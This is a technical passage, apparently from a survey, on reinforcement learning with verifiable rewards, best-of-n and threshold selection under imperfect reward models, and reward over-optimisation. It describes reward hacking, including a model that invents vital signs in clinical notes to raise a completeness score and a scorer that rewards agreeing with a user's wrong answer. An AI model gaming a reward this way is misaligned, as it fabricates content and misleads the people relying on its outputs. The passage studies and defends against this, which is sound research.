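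Another option is to sample more attempts per problem during training. *BroRL* (2025) proves that larger groups of attempts reduce a harmful part of each update caused by unsampled outputs. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from 8 to 32, pass@128 improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) also found that the base model matched or passed the model trained with ordinary GRPO as k rose to 256.

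In chess, researchers can estimate the probability a model gives to every legal move, so they can see how training changes individual choices. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small models on human games, then on examples of reasoning, and finally with RL on puzzles. RL raised pass@1 substantially, but pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced correct moves that the model already favoured. On harder ones, it sometimes lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, and sometimes reinforced a wrong move the model already favoured. Pass@k can therefore stay flat even when RL produces both gains and losses.

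### Adding solutions from a teacher

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports the largest gains over base models at the same number of draws. Its method has three rounds. In each round, the researchers draw 256 samples per training problem to find the problems that the model rarely or never solves. They train the model on a teacher's worked solutions for 20 to 43 problems near or beyond its current limit, then run GRPO on a larger set, which often includes problems that the model already solves within eight draws.

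The tests covered five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. The paper's training method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The base models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 draws, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. Models trained with the paper's method solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

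Those totals are uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the pass@256 scores imply 53 unsolved problems, but the paper reports 86. The two figures match for the Llama and DeepSeek models, where the trained models solved 129 of the 331 problems that the base models had missed. The base models might have solved some of these in another 256 draws, since zero successes in 256 is compatible with an acceptance rate of up to about 1.2%. In Bhatnagar's image study, the base model eventually solved half of the prompts that only the RL model had seemed able to solve.

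The base models' single-draw scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen2.5-7B scored 17.7% on MATH500, about half of what Yue and colleagues measured. If the prompt or grader caused many correct solutions to be marked wrong, part of the improvement could come from learning to present answers properly.

The method does not show that RL alone can enable a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, because the teacher's solutions add information from outside the model. That may not matter to a user. If thousands of draws from the base model yield no accepted sample, obtaining a few dozen worked solutions to similar problems may be a better use of effort than drawing more samples.

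### Picking out the correct sample

All these comparisons use problems with known answers. A user with a new mathematics problem may generate 256 attempts, several of them correct, and be unable to tell which. Pass@k counts this as a success because it measures only whether a correct sample exists. Yue and colleagues chose it to measure which problems the model can solve given many attempts, rather than how useful the model is in practice.

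A common substitute for a checker is to take the answer that appears most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. In 256 draws, the right answer appears about 13 times and the wrong one about 77 times, so the most common answer is wrong, and more draws make this outcome more certain. With a checker, the same model would need 20 draws on average to produce an accepted answer.

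A majority vote reliably succeeds when the acceptance rate is above one half, so a strict majority vote corresponds to Cover@0.5, as Dragoi and colleagues point out. At lower acceptance rates, the vote can still succeed if the wrong answers are spread over many values. A reward model can also choose between the samples, but how well it chooses depends on how accurate its scores are.

In the example of problems A and B, which model is better depends on whether there is a checker. With one, the base model solves both problems and the trained model solves only A. Without one, the trained model is better because it answers A correctly 95% of the time, while the base model does so only half the time and its correct answers to B are too rare to be of much use. Code with good unit tests has a checker, as do problems with known answers for which the user is collecting solutions. A chatbot that must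 return one answer to an unfamiliar question usually doesn't have one.

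## Checking that accepted samples are really good

A scorer that is right 99% of the time can still accept mostly bad samples if good ones are rare. Suppose 0.1% of a model's samples are good, and the scorer passes all of them and 1% of the rest. In 100,000 draws, 100 good samples and 999 bad ones pass, so only about 9% of the accepted samples are good. Drawing more samples doesn't change this percentage.

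### False acceptances

Let v be the share of samples that are truly good, s the probability that a good sample passes, and f the probability that a bad one passes. The share of accepted samples that are good, called the precision, is

$$\frac{v\,s}{v\,s+(1-v)\,f}.$$

The odds that a random sample is good are 1 to 999. Passing the scorer multiplies these odds by s/f = 100, which gives 100 to 999. For a precision of 90%, s/f would have to be about 9,000, so the scorer could pass at most about one in 9,000 bad samples.

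Measuring the acceptance rate does not reveal the problem. Here 1.1% of samples pass, so a pilot run would average about 91 draws per accepted sample, but each *good* sample takes 1,000 draws.

A second check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the first one's, so that a bad sample that passed the first check is no more likely than any other bad sample to pass the second. With the same 1% error rate, an independent second check removes all but ten of the 999 bad samples and raises the precision to 91%. Even one that passes 5% of bad samples would raise it to 67%. But two reward models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check passes half of the first one's false acceptances, the precision is only 17%. A different kind of test is therefore usually a better second check than a slightly more accurate version of the first.

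A better generator also helps. If 5% of samples are good instead of 0.1%, the original scorer alone gives a precision of 84%.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured false acceptances of computer programs. They filtered programs with the original unit tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, then ran the accepted programs on extended versions with many more tests. One accepted program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

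Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the extended ones. For many of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single unfiltered program from GPT-4o, a stronger model. Drawing more samples can't close that gap, because it doesn't change the fraction of accepted programs that are correct.

Stroebl and colleagues then looked for the best cap on attempts when a correct program earns 1 point and a false acceptance loses points. If a false acceptance loses 4 points, an accepted program is worth returning only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. With that penalty, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models in this test, even when the computation used didn't count against the score. Smaller penalties allowed more attempts, especially for some model families.

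The share of false acceptances rose with the cap because the mix of solved tasks changed. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with half of their draws correct and no false passes, and the other half are like the example at the start of this section. Sampling for each task stops at the first pass.

| Maximum draws per task | Easy tasks with an accepted sample | Hard tasks with an accepted sample | False share of all accepted samples |
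|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 9% |
| 100 | 100% | 67% | 36% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 45% |

Precision stays constant within each task, but it is lower among later acceptances because they come mostly from tasks where false passes outnumber correct answers. A user can detect this by measuring precision separately for samples accepted early and samples accepted only after many draws.

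### More draws or stronger selection

If the threshold stays fixed, using extra compute to draw more samples on a single prompt yields more accepted samples from the same distribution, with the same average quality and share of errors. Raising the threshold or taking the best of a larger n increases selection pressure, meaning that the rule favours high rewards more strongly, and this changes which samples are accepted.

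Always keeping the ten highest-scoring samples raises the threshold every time the sampling budget grows, which is easy to miss in practice.

The measured reward is the true quality plus an error, so selecting for high reward can select for either one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. In the milder case, the error is noise independent of quality. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, a sample whose reward is 4 points above the mean has a quality only 2 points above the mean, on average. Raising the threshold still improves quality, but only half as much as it raises the reward.

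In the more serious case, high-reward samples differ from the reward model's training data, and its scores no longer reflect quality. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra length stops helping. Quality can then fall as the reward rises. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

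### Over-optimisation under selection and training

Measuring over-optimisation with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of people. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then used a proxy to select answers or train a model, and measured the gold reward of the results.

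With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d).$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

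For the same change in gold reward, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model, as measured by KL divergence, than best-of-n did. This was true both while gold reward was rising and while it was falling. The two methods were more similar when compared at equal proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how heavily two methods have exploited a reward. Adding a KL penalty didn't help the model reach a higher gold reward at a given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

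Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment, which trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits direct alignment, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the over-optimisation.

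Newer work asks how much selection a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ. If J is the expected number of responses in the comparison data that could answer the current prompt, the gain in true quality is at most

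$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\mathrm{KL},\ \ln(1+J)\}}.$$

We can't use the data to identify a response better than the best of the J it covers. A threshold with acceptance rate p has a divergence of ln(1/p), so accepting fewer than about one in J responses can't raise this limit. Real reward models also generalise to responses outside their training data, so a user can't simply count J.

The experiment tested how the peak gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled between 600 and 300,000 pairs, which the researchers used to train proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They then used each proxy to select the best of n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation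 in this peak, while a line in M explained only 57.1%. The result was similar for exponential tilting, the idealised form of KL-regularised training.

Extra preference data therefore helped, but with steeply diminishing returns. For the smallest proxy, the data couldn't distinguish √(ln M) from ln M, which explained 99.0%. The peaks are also higher than a user should expect in practice, because finding the best n required the gold reward.

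### Coverage and regret

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives limits that apply to any method of choosing among a model's samples with an imperfect reward. They depend on two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the reward on the base model's samples. The other is the coverage coefficient, which measures how rarely the base model produces the outputs that the user wants. If h is the ideal output distribution and a is the base model, it is

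$$C=\sum_y h(y)\,\frac{h(y)}{a(y)}.$$

If h is the base model restricted to truly good outputs, the ratio of h's probability to the base model's is the same for every good output, so C = 1/v. In the example at the start of this section, C is 1,000.

Regret is the average true reward of h minus the average true reward of what a method returns. The paper proves that for any method and any achievable C of at least 16, there is a problem on which the method's regret is at least ¼·ε√C. The scorer in the opening example makes an error of 1 on about 1% of samples, so ε is 0.1 and the bound is 0.79. Filtering with that scorer has a regret of 0.91, since only 9% of accepted samples are good.

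Selection pressure amplifies the error. The earlier limit on hidden harm also applies to the squared error, so best-of-n multiplies its average by at most n, and the average size of the error is at most ε√n. For a threshold, the factor is 1/p instead of n, which gives

$$\text{average error among accepted samples}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt p}.$$

This bound depends on the acceptance rate but not on the number of draws. Raising the threshold enough to cut the acceptance rate to a quarter doubles the possible error, and drawing more samples does not change it.

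For best-of-n, the paper's upper bound on regret has two parts. One falls roughly as C/n, because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good output. The other grows as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's error, because a larger batch is also more likely to contain a bad output with a high score. The best n balances the two, but the user rarely knows what it is. Even with the best n, regret on some problems shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so cutting the reward model's error by a factor of 1,000 may cut regret by a factor of only 100.

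The paper's remedy is a form of soft acceptance in which the probability of keeping a sample rises in a straight line instead of exponentially:

1. Draw a batch of samples and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(r − λ, 0) over the batch equals β, a caution setting that the user chooses.
3. Reject samples that score below λ, and accept the others with probability (r − λ)/(r_max − λ), where r_max is the highest possible reward.
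4. Return the first accepted sample.

On the four-output model from earlier, β = 0.25 gives λ = 1. The method then always rejects A and B, accepts C half the time and always accepts D. It takes eight draws on average and returns C with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4. β controls the selection pressure, while a larger budget only makes the method more likely to finish and brings λ closer to its exact value. The number of draws needed is roughly proportional to r_max/β, whereas for the exponential version it can grow exponentially in r_max/β.

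The researchers tested both methods on GSM8K, which contains grade-school math problems, using Phi-3-Mini as the base model and up to 8,192 samples per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | Cautious acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
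| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

Each figure has an uncertainty of about 1 point. The remedy clearly helped only with the weakest reward model, where best-of-n made the answers worse than no selection. With the two largest, best-of-n did slightly better, although the researchers had picked the best β for their own method. They point out that answers to these problems are either right or wrong, which is the case where best-of-n should do well according to their theory. On this evidence, improving the reward model helps far more than changing the acceptance rule.

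### When a higher threshold stops helping

Whether a stricter threshold keeps improving quality depends largely on how often the reward makes very large errors. An error distribution is light-tailed if large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, and heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two results about thresholds when error and quality are independent:

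- If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of accepted samples grows without limit as the threshold rises.
- If the errors have a heavy tail, and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of accepted samples falls back to the base model's average.

A very high reward can come from the sample's quality, from error in the reward, or from both. If the errors are light-tailed, exceptional quality must account for part of the reward, but if they are heavy-tailed, the most likely cause is an enormous error on an otherwise average sample.

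The table shows how soon this can happen. It gives the calculated average true quality of accepted samples when quality follows a standard normal distribution and the error has the same standard deviation. The error follows either a normal distribution or a rescaled Student's t with three degrees of freedom, which has a heavy tail.

| Acceptance rate | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
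| 1 in 16 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 1 in 32 | 1.59 | 1.40 |
| 1 in 64 | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| 1 in 200 | 2.04 | 0.99 |
| 1 in 880 | 2.36 | 0.56 |
| 1 in 4,500 | 2.66 | 0.31 |

When one in 16 samples is accepted, the two kinds of error are almost indistinguishable. When only one in 4,500 is accepted, the user with heavy-tailed errors makes 280 times as many draws per accepted sample and gets much worse samples than at one in 16.

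Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good accepted samples if the size of the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre samples, those within one standard deviation of the average, have any error. The error is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. As the threshold rises, mediocre samples with large errors make up a growing share of the accepted samples, and the average quality of all accepted samples again falls to the base model's.

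Heavy tails also undermine the KL penalty in training. Suppose training raises the total probability of outputs with rewards above some huge value t to 1/t. The average reward then rises by at least about 1, and the KL divergence rises by roughly (1/t)·ln(1/P), where P is the base model's probability of a reward above t. When the tail is heavy, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows. A model can therefore have a high average reward and almost no KL penalty while its typical output stays the same. A reward with an upper limit prevents this.

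Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. Scores for ordinary model-written text looked approximately normal, which suggests that the errors are light-tailed too. But Gao and colleagues had found that quality fell under heavy selection, which shouldn't happen if errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality. So finding no heavy tail in a plot of the rewards doesn't rule out over-optimisation.

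### Finding the errors before training

If the scorer's errors are rare among the base model's outputs, a random sample of those outputs will probably miss them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with envelope sampling, a way to choose which outputs experts should label. The user corrects the scorer with those labels, then trains the base model against the corrected scorer.

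The candidates come from a model that someone has already trained against the uncorrected scorer, because that model is likely to have found its loopholes. Rejection sampling then shifts the selection towards the outputs this model rarely produces. Let q(y) be its probability for a whole output y, and W the largest factor by which the method may favour one output over another. For outputs rare enough to reach that limit, the acceptance probability is

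$$\frac{1}{1+(W-1)\,q(y)}.$$

With W = 1,000, the method keeps about half of the draws of an output with probability 0.001 and nearly all draws of much rarer outputs. A second setting can further lower the acceptance probability for more common outputs. For scorers within a set distance of the current one, the resulting distribution minimises the largest possible ratio of an output's probability under any model that training might produce to its probability of being selected for labelling.

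In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, wrote clinical notes from transcripts of medical consultations, and a larger model scored them for completeness. This scorer rewarded notes for recording vital signs such as blood pressure, even when the transcript didn't mention any. The researchers labelled eight notes, had another model rewrite the scoring instructions to fix any errors the labels revealed, and trained Qwen3-4B against the new scorer. They compared eight notes from the base model with eight chosen by envelope sampling.

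| After 128 training updates | Quality (0 to 1) | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Original completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| Scorer corrected with base-model notes | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |
| Scorer corrected with envelope notes | 0.658 | 1.0% | 0.852 |

The model that invented the most vital signs had the highest original completeness score of the three. Envelope sampling prevented this damage, but its notes were barely different in quality from the untrained model's. Another language model, not a physician, judged quality and counted the invented values, and the study used only three training seeds.

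The clinical rejection step was mild, accepting about 80% of candidates. The researchers also report that labelling outputs straight from the trained model was enough in this task. Most of the benefit may therefore come from examining outputs from a model trained against the scorer, which doesn't require the envelope calculation. The reweighting helps when the scorer overrates several kinds of rare output to different degrees, or when it underrates typical ones.

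A simpler test shows how much the choice of samples can matter. A model answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer, and the scorer rewarded agreement with the user. The model gave the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time. Labelling every right and wrong answer in the set took more than 14,000 draws from the base model but about 450 from the envelope.

Rejection becomes impractical when W is large, since the acceptance rate can fall almost as low as 1/W. In simulations with only five possible outputs, one accepted sample took an average of 240,000 draws in one setting and 13 million in another. The alternative is to train a model to produce the envelope distribution directly, by adding a bonus for rare outputs to the reward. In small simulations where the exact answer was known, one training method recovered the distribution in all 486 settings, while rejection with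 a limit of 200,000 draws collected the required 512 samples in only 252. But common optimisers often failed in the hardest settings, and the researchers haven't yet shown that this approach works for full language models.

### Auditing a run

The precision of an accepted set, meaning the fraction of its samples that are really good, can't be determined from its rewards, so someone has to measure it. Carefully checking a few hundred samples is usually enough to find serious problems.

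An independent check needs a scorer that is not used in the selection. This scorer should also work differently from the reward. The separate gene-annotation software used for the plasmids did, but the extended unit tests did only in part. If a user filters on the held-out scorer or picks the threshold that maximises it, the check is no longer independent.

**Inspecting samples near the threshold and far above it can reveal over-optimisation.** If the reward is working, samples far above the threshold should be at least as good as those near it. If people check 100 samples from each group and find 80 good ones near the threshold but only 60 far above it, the difference is about three standard errors and suggests over-optimisation. The remedy is to lower the threshold or repair the reward, because more draws won't help. With a pass-or-fail reward, nothing scores far above the threshold, so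 people can instead compare samples from prompts that passed quickly with samples from prompts that took many draws. Even if people check 60 accepted samples and find them all good, up to about 5% of the accepted set could still be bad, by the rule of three.

If half of the accepted samples are copies of one output, about half of a random audit sample will be that same output. It is more efficient to group near-copies first, inspect one from each group, and weight each result by the size of its group. A large group among the very highest rewards deserves particular attention because its outputs may all exploit the same loophole in the reward.

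**The whole audit should be repeated after fine-tuning**, because training on accepted samples reinforces false acceptances along with good samples. In the opening example, a model that learned the accepted distribution perfectly would pass every time, and 91% of its outputs would still be bad. Precision can also fall, because false passes may be easier to learn than good samples. Suppose training raises the acceptance rate from 1.1% to 50% while precision drops from 9% to 1%. Accepted samples are then 45 times as common, but good accepted samples are only five times as common. The break-even calculation should therefore use draws per good sample, with precision measured separately for each model.
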